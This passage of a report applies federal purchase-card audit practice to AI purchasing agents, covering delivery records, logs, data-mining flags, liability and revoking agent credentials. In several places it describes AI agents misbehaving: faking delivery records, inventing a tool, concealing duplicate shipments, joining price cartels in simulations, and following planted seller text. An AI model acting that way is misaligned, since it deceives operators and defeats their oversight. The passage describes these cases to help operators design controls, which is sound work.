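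A receiving clerk who sees "12 boxes" on the screen may also press "confirm" out of habit, without counting. The company can hide the order, have the clerk enter what arrived, and use software to compare the two. In the glove example, the clerk would enter 120, and the company would catch the mistake that both agents missed while the office could still return the unopened boxes. For electronics, the clerk can scan the serial number, which GAO needed when it tried to trace those 1,058 items.

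Some purchases are not physical goods. Separate software can test whether a domain name works or a license key opens the program. For a repair or a training course, the only good evidence comes from a person who saw the work or attended the course.

The buying agent should be able to read the delivery record but not write to it. Otherwise, an agent told to get tools to the maintenance shop by Friday may mark the order as delivered to complete the task. The operator's software should also flag any order with no confirmed delivery a week or two after the due date, so that a person can check it while the company can still dispute the charge. For expensive goods, buying from sellers who accept payment after delivery is safer, because the company can withhold payment until delivery is confirmed.

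## Keeping records and finding misuse after payment

Some bad purchases will get past the limits, the seller restrictions and the approver. To find them afterwards, an organization needs good records.

### What a purchase file holds

According to DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Use of the Government Purchase Card* (2024), a Defense Department cardholder has to document the request and its approval, keep an itemized receipt or invoice, and get another employee's written confirmation that the goods arrived. Someone who has never met the cardholder can use these records to find out who requested the goods, what the seller charged for, and whether they arrived.

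Purchase records are often incomplete. In GAO's 2017 review, 22 percent of micro-purchases lacked at least one of three records: 6 percent lacked an adequate receipt, 12 percent a documented request or advance approval, and 11 percent the approving official's sign-off. Usually somebody had lost the document, never written it, or left the agency. In several cases the official signed off only after GAO had asked for the evidence. Two agencies had relied on their bank to store approvals, but its system kept them for only two years, and the bank didn't think the three-year rule for transaction records applied to approvals.

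An incomplete file doesn't always mean that money was at risk. Eleven of the 60 incomplete files in GAO's sample were for cards that pay employees' transit fares. Nobody formally signed off on those charges, but the cards worked only with transport-related sellers and only up to each employee's approved monthly benefit.

The Department of the Interior gave cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases, and 17 of its 21 sampled purchases had no record of a request or advance approval. Interior argued that staff who fight wildfires or work in remote places can't always get approval first. GAO suggested a compromise that another agency already used, an annual authorization for named types of goods, such as road crew supplies. An operator of AI agents doesn't need such blanket authority, because an agent can't start without an instruction and software can save every instruction automatically.

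USPS OIG reviewed 890 card payments for building repairs and found that 252 of them, or 28 percent, lacked the required documents. The auditors picked 198 payments and added 692 others made to the same suppliers on the same days, so the 28 percent is not an estimate for all repairs. Some approving officials didn't know they had to keep the documents. When project managers left, their electronic files were eventually deleted, and some paper files were too disorganized to search. The same office's *Controls Over Expense Purchase Card Activity* (2020) had already recommended that managers remind staff of the retention rules. The later audit recommended another reminder and a central electronic archive. The archive seems more likely to work because it doesn't depend on staff remembering the rules.

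Postal managers disputed the cost of the missing records, which the auditors put at about $757,000. One project manager had since supplied documents for 83 of the payments, worth about $486,000, but the auditors accepted the documents for only five. The other files had problems such as missing cost estimates, invoices that didn't itemize labor and materials, and payroll sheets that didn't match the invoices. Even a complete file wouldn't expose every fraud, because a supplier who pays a bribe can also write an itemized invoice. In 2024, postal investigators had several open cases of employees who steered work to suppliers in return for bribes.

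### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

A federal employee who knowingly puts a false statement in an official record can go to prison. That threat makes a purchase file somewhat more trustworthy even before anyone checks it, but it does little to prevent carelessness. During the pandemic, Defense Department cardholders had to mark purchases that supported the response to COVID-19. From a sample of 127, the department's inspector general projected that 39 percent of the marked purchases had not supported the response, though they appeared to serve some other department purpose.

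An AI agent doesn't face even the threat of punishment for misdescribing its own purchase. The GPT-5 agent that described a nonexistent shopping tool to Andon Labs had nothing to lose by being wrong. An agent's notes are still worth keeping, because they can give investigators a lead. Grok 4.7's notes, for example, recorded its policy of concealing duplicate shipments. But proof should come from systems the agent can't edit.

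| Question | Cardholder's file | AI agent's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for what? | A written request, if someone wrote one | The instruction, saved before the agent receives it |
| What did the seller charge for? | A receipt that the cardholder uploads | The seller's order record and the payment company's record of the charge, collected directly |
| Who approved it? | The approving official's sign-off | An entry in the approval system, with the time |
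| Did it arrive? | Another employee's signature | An entry by whoever opened the parcel |
| What did the buyer do? | The cardholder's recollection | A log of pages read and commands sent, written by the software that runs the agent |

An agent's file can be much better than an employee's for the item in the last row. If an agent orders the wrong tools, the log can show whether the request was vague, the seller's page was misleading, or the agent misread a clear description. The operator should also save the model version, the standing instructions and the spending limits in force, because these may have changed before anyone investigates. The log should leave out full card numbers, because anyone who can read them could use the card.

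The operator also needs its own copies, because a payment company or AI company may delete its records on a schedule that suits its business, as the agencies' bank did. GSA planned to require banks to keep approval records for six years under the next SmartPay contract.

### What a signed mandate settles

Suppose an operator authorizes an agent to spend up to $400 on tools, and a seller charges $520. If the agent used a mandate, the operator can compare the signed limit with the seller's signed checkout record to show that the payment should have been refused. The mandate also protects the seller, who could produce the signature if the operator had authorized $520 and later regretted it. Either side's ordinary logs would be less convincing, since the company that keeps a log can usually alter it.

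The signature shows that someone used the operator's key, but a thief with a copy of the key would produce the same signature. It doesn't show that the signer understood the terms. In the attack that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated, the camera buyer wanted to spend $50 and signed for $80. The signature also doesn't show whether planted text influenced the agent's choice or whether the goods arrived. The operator therefore needs the log and the delivery record as well as the mandate. It should also keep the seller's full checkout record, because the hash in a mandate can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't be turned back into a list of goods and prices.

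### Sampling and data mining

Auditors use the records in two ways. They test random samples, which is how GAO got its failure rates, and they use data mining to search all the transactions for suspicious patterns, then investigate what they find. GAO's *Audit Guide* (2003) uses sampling to test whether the controls work, and data mining to find actual misuse that shows the consequences when controls fail. It also advises involving fraud investigators from the start, because they are good at thinking of ways around the controls.

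Sampling can estimate how common a problem is, but it finds few examples of anything rare. Data mining finds more because it picks out purchases that look suspicious, so its results can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Misuse made up 15 percent of one set of suspicious Army purchases, but the rate for all Army purchases was surely much lower.

Data mining also finds only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to test for. A random sample can turn up other kinds, so an operator should keep sampling even if its tests seem to work well.

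### The usual tests

Most tests look for something that is unusual in honest buying but has an innocent explanation often enough that a person must check. Auditors and agencies commonly use these:

| Pattern | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several charges from one seller within days | A split purchase | Repairs to different buildings |
| A charge just under the limit | A price arranged to avoid review | The item costs that much |
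| A seller of personal goods | A private purchase | An unusual but real need |
| A weekend or holiday charge | Private shopping | An emergency repair |
| The same amount twice | Double billing | Two identical orders |
| A round dollar amount | A gift card | A flat fee |
| A burst of orders at the end of the fiscal year | Spending to use up the budget | A seasonal need |
| At least 80 percent of an account's spending at one seller | Favoritism or a fake seller | A standing supplier |

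Some purchases match several patterns at once. DoD OIG's *Army Needs to Identify Government Purchase Card High-Risk Transactions* (2012) describes a cardholder at Fort Stewart, Georgia, who restocked recruitment and retention gifts around the end of fiscal year 2009. The cardholder made 405 purchases from 29 sellers for $1,023,519, keeping each under the $3,000 limit. One $2,994 order was for 267 shirts with an Army unit's logo. The cardholder placed 20 more orders with the same seller that day, totaling $53,687.

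Some purchases look like misuse but turn out to be legitimate. GAO investigated 20 purchases in its 2017 targeted search. A charge at a doughnut shop was for a Coast Guard vessel whose approved menu included doughnuts. A PayPal charge paid for two wigs that a doctor had requested for a patient at a veterans' hospital. At one housing office, the cardholders' names matched the sellers' names, as if they were paying themselves, but the office was using card accounts to pay its contracted housing inspectors, who couldn't start a payment for more than the approved amount.

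GAO judged none of the 20 charges improper, but one was a fraud in which an outsider used an account to buy something from iTunes. The cardholder noticed, had the account closed and got the money back, so GAO didn't count it against the agency. Cardholders are good at spotting such charges because they remember what they bought. An operator can get the same protection by having software match every charge to an order and report any charge without one.

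### How often the flags are right

Agencies automated these tests early. Nextgov's *DOD mines data to detect abuse* (2005) describes the Defense Department's first large searches, which ran in 2002 and 2003. The department's tools have since flagged hundreds of thousands of purchases, and the results have varied widely.

| Search | Flagged | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2002–2003 | 13,052 of 562,499 purchases | Defense officials | 182 of 1,357 cardholders (13%) had committed fraud or needed further investigation |
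| Army, June–November 2009 | 69,014 of 96,508 purchases | Auditors, who chose 112 of the riskiest | 17 of 112 (15%) broke the rules |
| GAO, fiscal year 2014 | 20 purchases chosen for review | GAO | None improper |
| Army, Air Force and defense agencies, fiscal years 2015–2016 | 310,259 purchases | Approving officials and coordinators | 427 (0.14%) invalid |
| Navy, fiscal years 2015–2016 | 335,626 purchases | Navy program officials | 3,852 (1.15%) invalid |

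The 2009 search flagged 72 percent of the purchases it examined as high-risk, too many to be much help to a reviewer. It became useful only when the program office picked out the 3,451 purchases it considered riskiest, from which the auditors chose their 112. The Army had detected only one of the 17 bad purchases in that group. It relied on manual reviews then, and its officials thought a data mining tool would be too difficult to introduce.

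GAO's result of zero can't support a firm conclusion about how common bad purchases were. If 13 percent of the purchases GAO drew from had been bad, as in the first Defense search, a random 20 would still have included no bad ones about 6 percent of the time. GAO also chose its 20 partly to learn how agencies used their cards, not purely at random.

The tool with the 0.14 percent rate was the Purchase Card On-Line System (PCOLS). When the department was introducing PCOLS, a random review had found 0.34 percent of purchases invalid. DoD OIG concluded in 2018 that PCOLS did worse than picking purchases at random. The Navy's tool, which its bank supplied at no extra cost, did about eight times better.

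Some of the blame probably belongs to the reviewers. Most of them had approved the purchases or supervised the program, and headquarters didn't check their conclusions. The deputy director in charge told the auditors that her office was not responsible for second-guessing them. If reviewers clear flags without looking, even an excellent tool will appear to be wrong nearly every time. The best evidence against PCOLS itself is a 2011 comparison in which the Navy ran the same transactions through both tools and found PCOLS less effective. However, the Navy was resisting an order to adopt PCOLS at the time.

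Many flags went unreviewed. PCOLS sent up to ten reminders over 51 days and then stopped. After 18 months it deleted the flag, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. By May 2017 it had deleted 5,592 unreviewed flags from the two fiscal years, and another 10,057 were still awaiting review. The department also couldn't inspect or change the tests, because it had bought the software without the rights to them. An operator who buys a fraud detection service for its agents should insist on the right to inspect and change the tests.

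The department has since replaced both tools with one called Insights on Demand, according to AFARS's *3-5. MasterCard Insights on Demand (IOD)* (2025), part of the Army's procurement rules. Under another part, *11-4. Data Mining Case Review and Closure*, the approving official must review each flag within 15 days of the end of the billing cycle, and a coordinator must close it within 30. If a flag is still open after that, a more senior coordinator must suspend the account. Local offices can adjust some of the tests so that certain flags close automatically, but the tool reopens a random 1 percent of those for a person to check. This takes little work and can reveal that someone has switched off a test that was finding real problems.

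No hit rate for the new tool seems to be public. Good software also doesn't guarantee that officials will use it well. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025), which covers travel cards rather than purchase cards, found that officials were not using their data systems effectively to identify misuse.

### Why most flags are false

Even a good test produces mostly false flags when bad purchases are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 purchases are bad, and a test catches 90 percent of the bad purchases but wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. It flags 90 bad purchases and 1,998 good ones, so only 4.3 percent of its flags are right.

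There are 999 good purchases for every bad one, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of the good ones produces far more flags than the bad ones can. The share of flagged purchases that are bad is therefore well below the roughly 90 percent that people often expect because the test catches 90 percent of bad purchases.

The test is still valuable, because if the company checked 2,088 purchases at random, it would expect to find about two bad ones instead of 90. But at ten minutes per flag, a reviewer needs 348 hours, or almost nine weeks, and sees 22 good purchases for every bad one.

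| Test | Bad purchases caught | Good purchases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 90 | 200 | 31% |

Reducing false flags by nine tenths improves the share of correct flags sevenfold and cuts the reviewer's work to about 48 hours, while catching almost every bad purchase barely improves that share. A company with too many flags should therefore first check which legitimate purchases trigger them. If one test keeps flagging the monthly phone bill, the company can exempt that seller up to the usual amount.

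The ten bad purchases that the test misses are among almost 98,000 unflagged purchases, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. To estimate how many bad purchases a test misses, the company can add 100 invented ones to a copy of its data and count how many the test flags. The result will overstate how many bad purchases the test catches if whoever invents them knows what the test looks for.

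### How $642,000 went unnoticed

A theft can continue for years when nobody runs a test that would catch it. In one case from GAO's 2008 review, a cardholder who worked as a purchasing agent at the Agriculture Department's Forest Service paid $642,000 to a boyfriend. The cardholder wrote roughly 180 checks between October 2000 and September 2006, drawing on the national budget for fighting fires. The two shared a bank account, and the money went on gambling, car and mortgage payments, dinners and shopping.

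After a whistleblower contacted the department's inspector general in 2006, the cardholder pleaded guilty to embezzlement and tax fraud. In November 2007 a court sentenced the cardholder to 21 months in prison and ordered full repayment.

The individual checks averaged about $3,600 and came two or three times a month, so they would not have stood out much. The total, roughly $107,000 a year to one private person, was far more suspicious. Adding up payments by recipient would have revealed it within the first year, but only if the data named the recipient. GAO's summary of the case lists no vendor, and card data are organized by seller, so such a test may have missed the checks. Someone other than the cardholder would also have had to run the test, since the cardholder was a program coordinator.

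Random reviews would probably have caught the theft too, though slowly. If an independent reviewer had examined a random 1 percent of all payments and recognized any false check among them, the chance of catching at least one of the 180 would have been about 84 percent. But that chance would have reached 50 percent only after 69 false checks, when more than two years had passed and $246,000 had been stolen. With a 5 percent sample, it would have reached 50 percent within 14 false checks, after about six months and $50,000 in losses.

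An AI agent would make the same number of bad payments before discovery, but could make them in much less time. If an agent makes one bad purchase a minute, a 5 percent sample will probably include one within 15 minutes. This limits the damage only if someone reviews the sample promptly. Under the Army's deadlines, a flag raised early in the billing cycle could stay open for almost two months.

### Choosing tests for an AI agent

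Some familiar tests for misuse become useless when the buyer is software. A weekend charge by an employee is suspicious because employees are normally off work then, but an agent may order tools at 3 a.m. on a Sunday because the request was next in the queue. Charges just under a limit also become less informative. If an operator tells an agent to find the best tool set for at most $400, a price of $399 may only show that the agent followed its instruction.

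Tests aimed at the people who request purchases are still useful, because a manager can still rush to use up a budget in September. But one agent may buy for fifty people, so the company has to group purchases by requester as well as by card.

Tests for duplicate purchases are more important when agents do the buying. An employee seldom orders the same tools twice in one afternoon by mistake, but an agent may do so if its first order has dropped out of its context window or a payment request is sent twice. Counting purchases per hour is also more useful for agents, because a sudden jump can reveal a faulty instruction before the total becomes large.

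The biggest gain comes from comparing the purchase with the instruction. For employees, the request is often missing or vague, so auditors must guess from the seller and the amount whether a purchase was legitimate. For an agent, the software that compares an order with the request before payment can repeat the comparison once the order settles. It would flag an ordinary purchase that nobody requested, but not an odd one that somebody did request, such as the wigs. This should greatly reduce false flags, which the base-rate example shows is the most important improvement.

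The comparison needs specific instructions, and it misses overpayment within the permitted price, such as the extra $2.45 that people with the weaker agent paid in Anthropic's market. A company can find such overpayment by having separate software look up the same product at other sellers soon after each purchase. Checking 100,000 purchases by hand would be very expensive, but software can check most standard products.

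Comparing a purchase with the instruction behind it won't reveal that the instruction was false. If an employee requests a laptop for a colleague who doesn't exist, the agent can buy exactly the laptop requested at a good price. The company has to catch the false request through its staff records, its delivery checks or somebody who knows the employee.

### Who reports an agent

A whistleblower can supply information that no purchase file contains, such as that a cardholder lives with the person receiving the checks. An agent has no private life for a neighbor or colleague to notice, so its operator has to collect reports from people who see the effects of its purchases.

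Sellers may notice that an agent keeps ordering the same thing, and employees know when they receive something they never asked for. The baristas at the Stockholm café, for example, could see the 3,000 rubber gloves arriving. The operator can print a contact address on every order and have the messages go to someone outside the team that runs the agent. It should also protect employees who report a colleague's false requests, since they face the same risk of retaliation as other whistleblowers.

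Budget holders can also detect misuse. A loss of $107,000 a year is easy to miss in a national firefighting budget, but a workshop manager with a budget of $2,000 a month would notice a missing $500. Charging each agent's purchases to the smallest sensible budget and sending that budget's manager a weekly list gives the information to someone with a reason to read it.

The agent could also report suspicious requests. Unlike a cardholder, it doesn't risk losing a job by reporting a supervisor's split purchase, and an agent that handles every request may see a pattern that no single cardholder could. But the base-rate problem also applies to its reports. If it wrongly reports 2 percent of good requests, people will soon stop reading its reports. Mixing fake requests in with real ones would show how many of the fakes the agent reports and how many honest employees it accuses.

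## Assigning responsibility and withdrawing authority

After an organization finds a bad purchase, it has to decide who pays for it, whether to penalize anyone, and whether the buyer may keep buying. Federal law settles most of these questions for a cardholder. When an AI agent makes the mistake, the operator usually bears the loss, and its most useful response is to take away the agent's means of paying.

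### What happens to a cardholder

The purchase card provisions of the Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012, in Title 41 of the U.S. Code, require agencies to recover the cost of any illegal, improper or erroneous purchase, if necessary by deducting it from the employee's pay. Agencies must also set penalties for misuse, including dismissal where appropriate. Because the law covers erroneous purchases, a cardholder can be penalized for an honest mistake. A separate law covers the Defense Department.

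OMB's rulebook, *A Risk Management Framework for Government Charge Card Programs* (2019), generally favors penalties that grow more severe with each offense, but an agency can impose the harshest one for a serious first offense. The worst cases are deliberate purchases for private gain that bring the agency little benefit. Before deducting money from an employee's pay, an agency must give written notice, let the employee inspect the records, and offer the chance to agree on repayment. Managers who suspect fraud must refer the case to independent investigators, such as the inspector general or the Justice Department. Stealing more than $1,000 of government money carries up to ten years in prison.

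Officials who direct a cardholder to make an improper purchase can also be liable. OMB requires them to repay the government and face discipline. Under this rule, the NASA supervisor who got a cardholder to buy him two iPods would have owed the money himself.

The certifying official, who confirms to the government's payment office that a bill is correct and lawful, takes a larger risk. A law dating from 1941 requires certifying officials to personally repay any improper payment they certified, even if they gained nothing from it. The head of GAO can excuse them if they relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. GAO can also excuse a payment made in good faith if no law specifically prohibited it and the government received value.

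Agencies that spend more than $10 million a year on purchase cards must report confirmed violations to OMB twice a year, jointly with their inspectors general, and describe the action they took on each. These reports contain few cases. The Commerce Department spent $145.6 million on the cards in fiscal year 2025, and its OIG's letter for that year mentions one pending case. The reports are also slow to appear. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no violations for the six months to March 31, 2026, but its inspector general's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) did not come out until July 28.

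Recent totals for dismissals and prosecutions are hard to find, so we have to rely on individual cases. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2013) reported that a Federal Aviation Administration cardholder had pleaded guilty in 2010 to stealing $123,774. Such cases show what the most serious offenders risk, but not what usually happens to someone who breaks a rule.

### Which penalties apply to an AI agent

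Most of these penalties need a person with a salary, a job or a body.

| Consequence for a cardholder | What is left when an AI agent buys |
|---|---|
| Repayment from pay | The agent has no pay. The operator can try to recover money from a seller, a card issuer, the developer or a dishonest requester. |
| Reprimand or training | The operator can rewrite the instructions or change the model, then test the result. |
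| Suspension of the card | Works fully. |
| Dismissal | The operator can stop using the agent, but a replacement may have the same fault. |
| Prosecution | Applies only to people, such as an employee who used the agent to steal. |
| Violation report | Works, if the operator records the cause and the fix instead of a punishment. |

The rule about officials who direct an improper purchase is especially useful for AI agents. An employee who tells an agent to split a $24,000 order has directed an improper purchase, just as a supervisor would by telling a cardholder to split it. The saved instruction is also better evidence than investigators usually get about a conversation between two employees.

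AI agents also complicate one of the standard warning signs. The military's *Violation and Disciplinary Categories* guide tells coordinators to watch for cardholders who let other people use their cards. An employee who pastes a company card number into an AI agent's chat window has done something similar. Without a policy on this, the company will have trouble deciding whether the employee broke a rule.

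### Tracing the cost of a wrong order

Suppose an employee asks a company's agent to buy a particular cordless tool set. The agent orders a different one for $390, and the seller doesn't accept returns. The loss might fall on the seller, the card issuer, the developer, the employee who set up the agent, or the company that operates it.

If a company's AI agent buys something the company didn't want, the seller can probably keep the money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed its actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 says that a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A company that gave an agent a card and told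 it to shop will struggle to argue that the agent's order isn't attributable to the company.

The 1999 law lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if it gave them no chance to correct the error, but it gives no similar right to a company whose software made the mistake. Ordinary contract law may still help the company if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. The customer who ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 from Andon Labs' vending agent would probably have lost in court, but a seller has no reason to suspect an ordinary $390 order for tools.

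The card issuer probably won't pay either. Since the 1970s, federal law has capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges at $50. But a charge counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Congress meant the cap for theft, and an agent that buys the wrong tools with a card its operator gave it seems much more like a careless assistant than a thief. The law on debit cards covers only consumer accounts, and its protection excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Whether software counts as such a "person" is unsettled.

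Businesses get less protection even against thieves. If a company gives ten or more employees cards from the same issuer, it can agree with the issuer to be liable for all unauthorized charges, though each employee's liability is still capped at $50. The card networks' "zero liability" promises also exclude certain commercial cards. An operator should therefore read its card agreement before assuming that the bank will cover charges on a stolen card number.

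Visa's and Mastercard's dispute rules separately let the issuer reverse a charge for listed reasons, including fraud, double billing, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match the seller's description. The usual deadline is 120 days. None of these reasons applies when the seller shipped exactly what the agent ordered.

Banks also lack the information to judge such a case, since a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a November banking conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. Visa and Mastercard are working on part of this problem. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that they have released products to manage the risks of AI agents and are developing a shared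 "know-your-agent" protocol with the payments company Ant International. Knowing which agent placed the order would help trace the $390 charge, but the company would still need a rule that entitles it to a refund.

That leaves the developer, the employee and the operator. AI companies' standard terms commonly cap their liability to a business customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A company that pays $3,000 a year for a model and loses $80,000 when its agents spend out of control might recover at most $3,000, and only if it can show that the developer was at fault. Larger customers may negotiate better terms.

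The developer's share of responsibility matters more when an agent harms outsiders. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The company that deployed it could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. The scenario is plausible, since Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations.

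A company can't escape such claims by blaming the software. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

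The operator usually pays for a large loss, because the employee who set up the agent could rarely cover it and employers can't always collect from employees. California, for example, generally prohibits employers from docking wages for losses caused by ordinary mistakes.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's card number | The issuer or the seller, unless the card agreement puts the loss on the operator |
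| The seller never delivers | The seller, if the operator disputes the charge in time |
| The seller bills one order twice | The seller, on the same condition |
| The agent orders the wrong product | The operator |
| An employee has the agent buy personal goods | The employee, if the operator can collect |

An operator should cap an agent's total spending at an amount the operator could afford to lose without any reimbursement from a bank or developer.

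### American Express's guarantee and a Senate bill

American Express plans to cover some losses that would otherwise fall on the operator. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that the company had announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered AI agents, at a time when few people were using agents to buy things. American Express describes the terms in *The next generation of commerce* and says it will offer the protection "in the future".

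The agent must be registered with American Express and must send the company a record of the purchase the customer authorized. If the agent then buys something different, the customer must first try to return it. American Express would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs resulting directly from the error. It may reject a claim when the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

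In the cordless tools example, the company would have a strong claim if its request gave a product number and a maximum price, but probably not if it asked for "a really nice set." The guarantee therefore gives operators a better incentive to write specific instructions than one that paid for every disappointing purchase. But it would cover only US credit cards issued by American Express, which can change the terms at any time, so an operator shouldn't relax its own limits because it expects to be reimbursed.

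Congress has not passed a law on this question, but Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to do so under documented, limited and revocable authority, and to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require records that connect the whole transaction from the user's request to the seller. In the dispute over the unwanted shirt, the shop, the AI company and the payment service could still each produce an accurate record that doesn't settle whether the agent had permission to buy.

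### A named person or the firm

Federal rules require every purchase card to have a named cardholder and a separate named approving official. A company could similarly make an employee responsible for each AI agent's purchases. Companies and their staff disagree about what this responsibility should include, and the hardest question is whether the employee should bear the cost of the agent's errors.

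The best argument for naming a responsible employee is that otherwise nobody may act. The team that builds an agent can assume that finance is watching its spending, while finance assumes that the team is. A named employee knows that they must deal with an alert at 3 a.m. Personal consequences also discourage shortcuts, such as raising a spending limit to stop the agent from asking for approval. Investigators also need to know whom to ask. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions. If an agent orders tools under an employee's login, the records may not show whether the person or the software placed the order.

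The argument for holding the firm liable starts with its ability to prevent the loss. The firm chose the model, decided how many people would review the model's purchases, and kept the savings from employing fewer buyers. It can also spread losses over thousands of purchases or insure against them. A named employee may have had no say in these decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

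An approving official at the Department of Veterans Affairs with far too many purchases to review is the obvious person to blame for a bad one, even though the department assigned the workload. The same would be true of a company employee who reviews agents' purchases. A reviewer who checks 72 purchases a day handles about 18,000 a year. If one in a thousand is bad and the reviewer catches 70 percent of those, five or six will get through each year. If the reviewer had to repay them at $400 each, they would owe more than $2,000 a year despite doing the job reasonably well. A sensible employee would refuse the job or reject every purchase that looked slightly unusual.

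Defenders of personal liability can cite certifying officials, who have been subject to it since 1941 but can be excused when reasonable diligence would not have revealed the problem. Without that exception, their liability would be hard to defend. A company that wants to hold a named person liable for an AI agent's spending should adopt the same exception.

On balance, the firm should pay for the agent's errors, while the named person should have specific duties and the power to carry them out, including the power to stop the agent without asking permission, lower its limits, and refuse to put it into service. The firm can then discipline that person for things they controlled, such as ignoring an alert or turning off a spending cap, but it should not discipline them because the model misread a page that no reasonable person would have checked. If a reviewer reported an impossible workload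 and a manager did nothing, the manager is responsible for the resulting losses.

### Cards and credentials that outlive their purpose

Agencies must cancel a purchase card immediately when the cardholder leaves. They must also cancel the card of anyone who transfers within the agency, unless the new unit falls under the same purchase card authority, and check periodically whether each cardholder still needs a card. Bureaucracy Times reports that the 2026 Transportation audit found cards still open after employees had left.

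A former employee's unused card is still a risk, because a thief could find the number and no cardholder is checking the statement. The same problem affects computer accounts. Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026) describes an audit of US Customs and Border Protection, where hundreds of contractors and employees who had left or transferred still had access to systems holding national security data and biometric records.

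The problem is likely to be worse with AI agents. An employee's departure at least triggers a final paycheck and the return of a laptop, but a project that used an agent can end without anyone noticing that the agent can still buy things. Deleting the agent may not help, because its card number, its access keys for the payment company, its logins at suppliers' websites and its key for signing mandates can all remain valid, and anyone who has a copy can use them.

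Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. Suppose a company creates 20 agent cards a month, each for a task that takes about a week, and staff forget to close 5 percent of them. After a year, 12 forgotten cards are still open. If each has a $2,000 monthly limit, they expose the company to $24,000 of spending a month for no benefit. If every card expires after 14 days, usually no more than one forgotten card will be open at a time.

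The authority itself can also expire. Fortune suggests turning the request for a shirt into limits that other systems can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't pass purchasing power to another agent. Likewise, a permission to buy tools by Friday should end on Friday. South points out that some long tasks outlast agents' access tokens, which are temporary digital passes to a service. Such tasks need a secure way to renew the token. The agent can request the renewal, but a system it doesn't control should first check that the task is still open.

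### Keeping an inventory

An operator can't cancel a credential that it doesn't know about. The 2012 Act requires agencies to keep a record of every cardholder and the limits on each card. An inventory for AI agents needs more detail, because a single agent may have several ways to pay. For each credential, it should list:

- the agent and the task that use it
- the employee responsible for the agent
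- the spending limit and expiry date
- the date of the last purchase
- the steps for canceling it

The company should compare this inventory every week with each payment provider's list of active cards and keys. If a card or key is on a provider's list but not in the inventory, the company should freeze it before finding out who needs it.

The name of the responsible employee is also useful because the company should pause the agent when that employee leaves, until someone else takes over. This is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. If it uses the employee's login, the company has to choose between stopping the agent and leaving a former employee's account open. Separate credentials also make clear which purchases the agent made.

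### Stopping an agent immediately

When an agent goes wrong, the operator should stop its spending before looking for the cause. The fastest way is usually to freeze the account that funds all the agent's cards. The operator should then revoke the agent's access keys and supplier logins, since an agent without a card can still order on credit. After that, somebody should save the agent's log and shut it down. The operator also has to cancel open orders and subscriptions, because freezing a card doesn't cancel a contract and sellers may still collect charges that the bank has already approved.

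Revoking a token doesn't always stop an agent's spending immediately, because some services check only whether the token has expired, not whether its issuer has canceled it. If no other limit applies, an agent that makes one $500 purchase a minute could spend $30,000 with a token that lasts an hour, but $7,500 with one that lasts 15 minutes. Short-lived tokens therefore help limit losses even when an operator has a good shutdown procedure.

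An agent may also have delegated part of its task to other agents. South warns that chains of agents and sub-agents make authority hard to trace. Canceling the first agent's authority should automatically cancel any authority it passed on. An operator can test this by having a test agent delegate a $1 purchase to a second agent, revoking the first agent's access, and measuring how long the second can still buy. If nobody has run this test, the operator should assume that the shutdown procedure has gaps.

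### Suspending every copy with the same fault

Suspending a cardholder also warns that person's colleagues, but suspending an AI agent only stops that agent from buying.

An agency can replace a dishonest cardholder with an honest one, but replacing a faulty AI agent may change nothing. If the new agent has the same model and instructions, it is effectively the same agent. Other copies may also have the fault, so how many agents to suspend depends on where the fault is.

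| Likely source of the fault | What to suspend |
|---|---|
| One badly written request | That task |
| Standing instructions | Every agent that uses them |
| The model version | Every agent that runs on it |
| Planted text on a seller's website | All agents' purchases from that seller |
| A stolen card number | That card |

When the operator does not yet know which row applies, it is safer to suspend every agent that shares the model or the instructions, then restore them as the investigation rules out causes. This is practical only if people can take over urgent purchases, so at least one employee should keep a working card and know how to use it. Otherwise managers will hesitate to stop the agents, because doing so would block urgent purchases, as the $1 card limits did in 2025.

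### Restoring authority

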